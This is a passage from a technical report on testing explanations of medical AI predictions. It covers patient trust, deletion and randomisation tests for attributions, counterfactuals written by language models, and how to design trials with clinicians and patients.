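Patients usually hear a recommendation from a doctor who has seen an AI's output. The gastroenterology review recommends telling patients clearly which part is the algorithm's estimate and which is the clinician's final recommendation. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, 2026) reports two experiments on how people react to this information. Members of the German public, 489 in the first and 570 in the second, imagined four visits to an eye doctor.

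In the first experiment, people trusted the doctor's decision less when the AI had suggested a diagnosis than when it had only highlighted features in the images (5.00 versus 5.37 on a seven-point scale). They also felt more strongly that their individual circumstances had been neglected. Their willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly. In the second experiment, the same loss of trust occurred when the doctor looked at the images and the AI's output together, but not when the doctor had first assessed the images independently. Participants wrote that a wrong output might bias the doctor.

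That worry is reasonable, given the experiments on clinicians. A doctor who formed a view first can tell the patient, "I looked at your results before I saw the computer's estimate." For this to be true, the clinic has to organise the work so that doctors form a view before they see the estimate.

The name of the tool also affects trust. In *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, participants trusted a doctor working alone most, a doctor with a risk calculator less, and a doctor with AI least. Yet they preferred decisions informed by a risk calculator, and more often said they would act on advice from a doctor with a risk score than from one with AI. A clinic could honestly call the invented three-input formula a risk score, but calling a neural network one to gain acceptance would withhold something patients evidently care about.

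Patients' views on accuracy and explanation depend on how researchers ask. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* reports a dermatology survey in which patients gave more weight to explainability than to diagnostic accuracy (26.6% against 20.6%), and 41.6% would not rely on an AI whose decisions neither they nor the clinician could trace. When British citizens' juries had to choose between a more accurate system and a more explainable one, 86% to 92% of jurors chose accuracy for health care. Patients' liking for an explanation therefore does not justify using a less accurate model, and patients should be told how accurate the model is.

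For the invented patient, a doctor could combine the parts that work:

"About 25 in 100 people with your age, smoking and blood pressure have a heart attack or stroke within ten years, and 75 do not. For an average person your age, it is 11 in 100. This estimate comes from a risk calculator that leaves out family history. Did your parents or siblings have heart trouble early in life? I would also like to measure your blood pressure again, because a lower reading could change my advice. Stopping smoking and lowering your blood pressure would both reduce the risk, and I can show you what studies have found about each."

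The wording combines a count of people with an age-matched attribution, and takes treatment effects from clinical studies rather than from a counterfactual. The question about family history lets the patient correct the result, since they may be the only person in the room who knows the answer.

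## Testing an explanation before it is used

Developers can use software alone to test whether an explanation is faithful, before any clinician or patient sees it, but they need a trial to find out whether it helps people. They should run the faithfulness tests first, because these cost much less and because a trial of an unfaithful explanation mostly measures how persuasive it is.

### Deletion tests for attributions

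If an attribution is faithful, replacing the inputs that scored highest should change the prediction most. The table shows the results of replacing the invented patient's values, one at a time, with the average patient's.

| Input replaced | New risk | Fall in risk | SHAP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 14% | 10.8 points | 8.0 points |
| Smoking | 16% | 9.0 points | 6.4 points |
| Systolic pressure | 18% | 6.7 points | 4.6 points |

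The falls have the same order as the scores, so the ranking passes. The sizes differ because SHAP averages over every order of adding the inputs. Sarpong and Commey describe a stricter measure, infidelity, which also checks the sizes:

infidelity = average of (sum of the replaced inputs' scores − actual change in the output)²

For smoking alone, the squared difference is (6.4 − 9.0)² = 6.8. On the log-odds scale, it is zero for every input because the invented model only adds the inputs' contributions. A clinician deciding which input to check only needs the inputs to be ranked in the right order.

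When a model has many inputs, the software replaces them one after another, starting with the highest score, and plots the prediction at each step. The invented patient's risk falls from 25% to 14%, 9% and 6%. In the reverse order, it falls from 25% to 18%, 11% and 6%. The better ranking makes the curve fall faster, leaving a smaller area under it. An insertion test starts with everything removed and restores the highest-scoring inputs first.

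The test has to use the same baseline as the attribution. If it replaces a 60-year-old patient's values with those of the average 60-year-old, age doesn't change, and a ranking that puts age first would fail.

"Removed" is harder to define for an image. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared heat maps for a network that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They removed patches of the scan in several ways, including attention masking, which makes the network ignore a patch instead of replacing the patch with a black or white square. The table gives the area under the deletion curve (lower is better) for three kinds of heat map and for removing patches in random order.

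| | Black patches | White patches | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the best heat map scored almost the same as a random order, probably because the blackened scans were unlike any the network was trained on. The same two methods came top with every kind of removal, with scores too close to separate, although Poolpol and colleagues emphasise that the ranking of the methods changed. A developer should always include a random order in the test, and distrust any kind of removal under which it scores as well as the heat maps.

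One way to test a feature attribution method is to delete the pixels it scores highest from all the images and train a new network on what remains. If the scores were right, the new network should do much worse than one trained on images with random pixels deleted. Several popular methods did little better than random on this test. However, the new network is a different model and may learn to make the diagnosis from pixels that the original ignored.

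Agreement with an expert's outline cannot replace these tests. Da Silva (2026), in *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, compared heat maps for networks that detect cancer in lymph node tissue. Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, matched the pathologists' outlines best, with an overlap of 0.52 against 0.46 for SHAP. Overlap here is the area shared by the highlighted region and the outline, divided by the total area they cover together. SHAP did best on the deletion test. Da Silva recommends Grad-CAM++ for busy clinics and SHAP for research, but a pathologist who must catch the network's mistakes also needs the map that is faithful to the network. The comparison with the outlines covered only images that the networks had classified correctly, so it cannot show which map would look wrong when the network is wrong.

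### Random weights and small changes

A heat map can look sensible without depending on what the network has learned. The developer can test for this by replacing the model's weights with random numbers and computing the explanation again. Suppose the invented model's weights for age, blood pressure and smoking become 0.01, 0.05 and −0.3. The scores should change to +0.10, +1.00 and −0.24, which puts blood pressure first. If the software still put age first, its scores could not have come from the model.

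Some methods fail when they are tested on a trained network and a random one. Guided backpropagation, an early way of drawing heat maps, produces much the same picture for both because it mostly traces the edges in the image. Sarpong and Commey's summary of the published tests lists Integrated Gradients as passing and gives mixed results for the Grad-CAM family. Passing shows only that the explanation depends on the network's weights, so an inaccurate explanation can still pass.

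A stability test makes a small change to the input that should not matter and measures how much the explanation changes. If the invented patient's blood pressure were 151 instead of 150, the pressure score should rise from +0.40 to +0.42 and the other scores should stay the same. In *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues at the FDA tested heat maps for a network that finds lesions in synthetic mammograms. They lowered the simulated radiation dose and rotated the images. The heat maps changed noticeably while the network's accuracy stayed the same. The change in dose is the more useful test because some of the rotations were as large as 50 degrees, which is not a small change.

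Lago and colleagues call consistency the first step in evaluating an explanation. But software that highlighted the same spot in every image would be perfectly consistent, so the explanation should also change when the prediction does.

Developers need to repeat the tests whenever they retrain the model. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, measured the overlap between heat maps from an earlier and a later stage of training for each of three chest X-ray networks. They used only images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages.

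| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.52 | 0.38 |

InceptionV3 looks the most stable with LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 does with the other heat-map method. A company that reported only the LayerCAM figure for InceptionV3 would give too favourable an impression. Elangovan and Ting therefore want developers to name the method when they claim stability, and to check the claim with a second method.

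### When attribution methods disagree

Elangovan and Ting cite a survey in which 84% of practitioners had encountered conflicting explanations of the same prediction. The practitioners had no agreed way to resolve the conflicts and used rules of thumb.

Much of the disagreement between explanation methods comes from their settings. Sarpong and Commey argue that a difference between two methods reveals something about the model only if both use the same baseline and remove inputs in the same way. For the invented patient, two programs could rank different inputs first simply because one compares the patient with everybody and the other with people of the same age. *GRANITE* (2026) describes two other causes of disagreement: inputs whose effects depend on each other and inputs that tend to rise and fall together.

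A developer can work through these causes in turn:

1. Give both methods the same output, scale, baseline and background sample.
2. Add up the scores of inputs that measure nearly the same thing, such as two blood pressure readings.
3. Change the disputed input in the patient's record and run the model again.
4. If the methods still disagree about which input matters most, leave the ranking off the clinical screen or state that it is uncertain.

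Averaging the two explanations, as some researchers recommend, can produce a score for a comparison that nobody asked for. In the example, age would get a score of +0.35, halfway between +0.70 and 0, which is the correct score for a comparison with a 55-year-old.

Explanations can also differ because the models differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) studies models that make the same predictions but get different SHAP scores. A hospital that replaces its model with an equally accurate one may therefore give the same patient the same risk estimate but a different explanation for it. Neither explanation has to be wrong, but the hospital should tell staff beforehand that explanations may change.

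### Counterfactuals and similar cases

To test a counterfactual, the developer enters the changed values exactly as the screen shows them and runs the model. At a pressure of 135, the invented model gives 19.8%, so the statement "below 20%" is true. If the software found 135.4 and the screen rounds it up to 136, the statement is false, because the model gives 20.1% at 136.

Experts need to judge whether altered patient records are plausible. Clinicians can review a mixture of real and altered records without knowing which are which, and mark any that describe a patient who could not exist. They should also mark changes that nobody could make, such as becoming younger.

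Language models now write counterfactuals too, but these often fail when the model is rerun on the changed case. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026), six models answered 150 medical exam questions, then tried to make the smallest realistic change to each case that would make a specified different answer correct. Only 228 of the 900 attempts were valid. In one of these, the model doubled a patient's weight, which doubled the right dose of heparin. In 385 of the 672 failures, the model changed the case but still gave its old answer. For example, one model changed the sex of a man with bowel inflammation, which didn't change its answer. Another model answered 82% of the questions correctly but produced valid counterfactuals for only 10%.

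The test was hard because the target was the first other option on the list, and some options may be impossible to reach with a small change. Two of the six models, rather than clinicians, judged whether the changes were realistic, and one of these two graded some of its own attempts. A developer can still repeat the main check, which needs only a second run of the model.

When the explanation is a list of similar cases, the developer can test it by varying the distance measure. In the earlier example with three stored patients, the distance measure determined whether the doctor saw an alarming case or a reassuring one. With a full database, the developer can repeat the search with several reasonable measures and record how many of the 50 patients stay on the list and how much the outcome count changes. The choice of measure hardly matters if the count ranges from 12 to 14, but if it ranges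 from 7 to 18, the screen should not present "13 of 50" as a fact about the patient.

If the model uses the example cases to make its prediction, the developer can also delete the closest ones and check that the prediction changes. For a points score, the developer only needs to check that the printed table matches the software.

### Changing the facts that a rationale cites

If a rationale cites smoking, the developer can change the record to "non-smoker" and run the model again to see whether its answer changes. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran a similar test with the same six language models and 150 questions. Each model answered the questions and listed the clinical concepts behind each answer. The researchers then removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again. Removing a cited concept changed the answer only 23.3% of the time,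 ranging from 19.2% for symptoms to 31.8% for anatomy.

The other 77% were not necessarily made up, because a case often contains more evidence than the answer needs. For example, the invented model gives a 70-year-old smoker with a blood pressure of 180 a risk of 55%. Replacing the age with the average lowers the risk to 23%, replacing the blood pressure lowers it to 31%, and replacing smoking lowers it to 41%. All three risks are above the treatment threshold, so no single replacement changes the recommendation, even though the formula used every input. By Bolla and colleagues' measure, all three reasons would count as unused.

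Some of the changes in answers may be due to chance, because a language model can answer the same question differently on different runs. In the paper's worked example, the answer changed after "DiGeorge syndrome" was removed, although the case as printed never mentions that diagnosis. Chance could also explain why cited concepts mattered more often when the answer was wrong (39.8%, against 21.2% when it was right) and when a model was inconsistent. A model whose answers vary between runs will often change its answer after any edit, even an irrelevant one.

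A better test would repeat the unchanged question as a control, remove facts both one at a time and in groups, and record the probability of each answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* proposes a measure that uses these probabilities to track shifts in the distribution of possible answers, rather than only changes in the final answer. The thesis also cites the more basic objection that such tests show only that a model's reasons and answers are consistent with each other, not that the same computation produced both. The six models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the percentages may not apply to newer ones.

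Bolla and colleagues also found that pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited. They warn against treating agreement between models as confirmation. The warning is sensible, but repeated runs of a single model shared only about 3% to 14% of their concepts, so the low overlap between models may mostly reflect variation in how they word their lists.

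When a language model explains another program's prediction, the developer has to rerun that program to test the explanation. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) splits such explanations into single claims and checks each one. The sample rationale from the start of this report, "This patient's risk is high because years of smoking and raised blood pressure have damaged the arteries," contains five claims.

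| Claim | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The patient smokes | Patient's record | True |
| The patient has smoked for years | Patient's record | Not recorded |
| Blood pressure is raised | Patient's record | True: 150 |
| Smoking and blood pressure raised the prediction | Replace each with the average and rerun | True: 25% falls to 16% or 18% |
| The arteries have damage | Model's inputs | Not something the model uses |

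The check also has to cover omissions. This rationale never mentions age, which moves the prediction more than either of the inputs it cites.

### Can an explanation validate a single decision?

In 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued that post-hoc explanations cannot show a clinician whether to trust the AI about a particular patient, though many people want them for this purpose. A post-hoc explanation is an approximation, and it may be wrong for that patient without anyone noticing. Even with an accurate heat map, the clinician has to guess what the network responded to, and will tend to assume it was what a doctor would respond to. A sensible-looking explanation therefore does not show that the prediction is right. Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can help developers find faults across many patients, but for safety they would rely on thorough validation of the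 whole system.

Evidence on heat maps supports testing explanations before they are used. A 2022 study reported by Harvard Catalyst found that heat maps located disease on chest X-rays less well than radiologists did. Rajpurkar, a co-author, said the maps were not yet reliable enough to validate individual decisions, according to The Decoder. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that a persuasive explanation may increase trust without helping clinicians tell right outputs from wrong ones.

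Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that the argument applies mainly to images. Unlike a single pixel, an entry such as "glucose" has a clear meaning, so a doctor can compare its score with what they know. If the AI has treated a laboratory result as harmless and the doctor finds it worrying, the doctor has a specific reason to doubt the prediction. This is the best reply for patient records, provided the attribution has passed the tests above. It also changes what the explanation is for. The invented patient's attribution cannot validate the 25%, but it can give the doctor a reason to measure the blood pressure again.

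Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring offer a different defence in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (2026). They argue that doctors' own explanations often don't match how they reached a judgement, but colleagues still rely on them. An approximate explanation can still help a user predict how the output would change with the input, and can make doctors more accurate. As evidence, they cite the experiment by Senoner and colleagues, including its conclusion that experts with explanations overruled more wrong predictions, though this was true only of the factory workers and not of the radiologists. The comparison with colleagues is also limited, because a doctor who doubts a colleague's reason can ask a further question.

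A model that passes validation may still perform poorly in a new hospital. People who think validation is sufficient often point to drugs such as paracetamol and lithium, which doctors prescribe because they work, although nobody fully understands how. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, collect the arguments on both sides, including the objection that a drug's effect usually carries over to another hospital, whereas a model's accuracy may not. For example, an eye-disease model that had outperformed specialists ran into trouble in a Thai hospital, where poor lighting made many of the images unusable. Blackman and Veerapen answer that information about a model's training and testing exposes such limits better than explanations of single predictions do. They are right in this case, because a heat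 map explaining a prediction would not have made the images usable.

*The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, a 2024 review, found 27 papers arguing that medical AI can be acceptable without explanations and 17 arguing that it cannot. The dispute is about whether to require explanations, and someone who rejects the requirement can still find them useful.

Cinà and colleagues call the choice between validation and explanation a false one, and little in the original argument contradicts them. Validation measures how often the system is right. An explanation may help a doctor notice when the system is wrong, but only an experiment can show whether a particular explanation does.

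### A trial with clinicians

The trial should randomly assign clinicians, or the cases they read, to at least three arms:

- **No AI** shows how well clinicians do by themselves.
- **Prediction only** shows what the AI's answer adds.
- **Prediction with explanation** shows what the explanation adds to the answer.

Without the second arm, evaluators could mistake the prediction's effect for the explanation's. A fourth arm could show an empty explanation, such as a heat map from another patient. If it changes decisions as much as the real explanation does, people are not being persuaded by the content. Hatherley and colleagues cite research in which explanations with no content produced about as much self-reported trust as real ones.

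The cases must include wrong predictions, and these should resemble the errors the system will make in use, such as those caused by a mistyped value, a patient outside the model's scope, or a shortcut like the chest drain. The software should generate the explanation for each error in the usual way. If researchers write it by hand, they may make the fault easier or harder to see than it would be in the clinic. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues excluded from their review 19 studies in which a person had simulated the AI, because real models and explanation methods have limits that a simulation lacks.

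A trial should show the AI's output at the same point in the task as in the planned use. If clinicians will form their own view first, they should do so in the trial, which also lets the researchers see which answers the AI changed. If the hospital has not decided, half the participants can answer first and half can see the AI first. The order of the arms should also vary between participants. In several of the experiments described earlier, everyone saw the explanation last, so practice may have produced part of the benefit.

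Suppose doctors in an invented trial make 200 yes-or-no readings in each arm, and the AI is right in 160 of them.

| | Prediction only | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI is right | 150 of 160 | 156 of 160 |
| Correct when the AI is wrong | 16 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Correct overall | 166 of 200 (83%) | 166 of 200 (83%) |
| Under-reliance | 10 of 160 (6%) | 4 of 160 (2.5%) |
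| Over-reliance | 24 of 40 (60%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |

A report of overall accuracy would conclude that the explanation made no difference. In fact, doctors accepted six more right answers and six more wrong ones. What this means for a hospital depends on how often the AI is right there:

overall accuracy = a × (share correct when the AI is right) + (1 − a) × (share correct when the AI is wrong)

Here a is the AI's accuracy. If it falls to 70%, perhaps because the hospital uses a different scanner, the expected totals are 0.7 × 93.75% + 0.3 × 40% = 77.6% with the prediction only and 0.7 × 97.5% + 0.3 × 25% = 75.8% with the explanation. At 90%, the total is higher with the explanation, at 90.3% against 88.4%. The calculation assumes that doctors behave the same way whatever the AI's accuracy. They may become more suspicious of a less accurate system, but only if they notice its mistakes.

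Two hundred readings per arm are too few to establish the rise in over-reliance. With only 40 wrong predictions in each arm, the 95% interval for the 15-point difference runs from about −5 to +35 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, the trial would need about 150 wrong predictions per arm, or 750 readings per arm if the AI is right 80% of the time. It would need even more if each doctor contributes many readings, because decisions by the same doctor tend to be similar. Researchers can get by with fewer readings if they include more AI errors than normal and then use the formula to calculate the result for a realistic error rate. The share of errors should not be too high, because doctors who meet many errors may become more careful than they would be at work.

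The totals also give every mistake the same weight. A trial of a cancer detector should report missed cancers and false alarms separately for each arm, along with the time per reading.

### A separate trial with patients

The trial with clinicians cannot show whether patients understand the explanation. Students and paid volunteers are a weak substitute in this test for people who face the decision. Researchers could give patients the risk alone, the risk with one form of explanation, or the clinic's usual conversation, and should measure three things in each group.

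The first is comprehension, with questions that have right answers. For the invented patient, they could ask:

- "Out of 100 people like you, how many will have a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years?" The answer is 25.
- "If you stop smoking today, will your risk be 14 in 100?" The answer is "probably not that low at first".
- "Which of these does the calculator leave out?" The list should include family history.

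Researchers next ask whether the patient would start treatment, come back for another blood pressure reading, try to stop smoking or do nothing. They have to decide beforehand which actions would be reasonable. Declining the tablets is not a failure if the patient understands the risk, but a patient who declines because they expect quitting smoking to lower the risk to 14% immediately has misunderstood the explanation.

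Satisfaction is worth recording because people may ignore an explanation they dislike, but it should not decide the result. If 90 of 100 patients like the counterfactual and 40 of them take the 14% as a promise, the clinic needs different wording.

Some patients should also see a result based on a wrong entry, such as "smoker" for somebody who has never smoked, and a researcher should correct it straight afterwards. The share of these patients who notice the mistake shows whether the explanation lets patients catch errors they are best placed to find.
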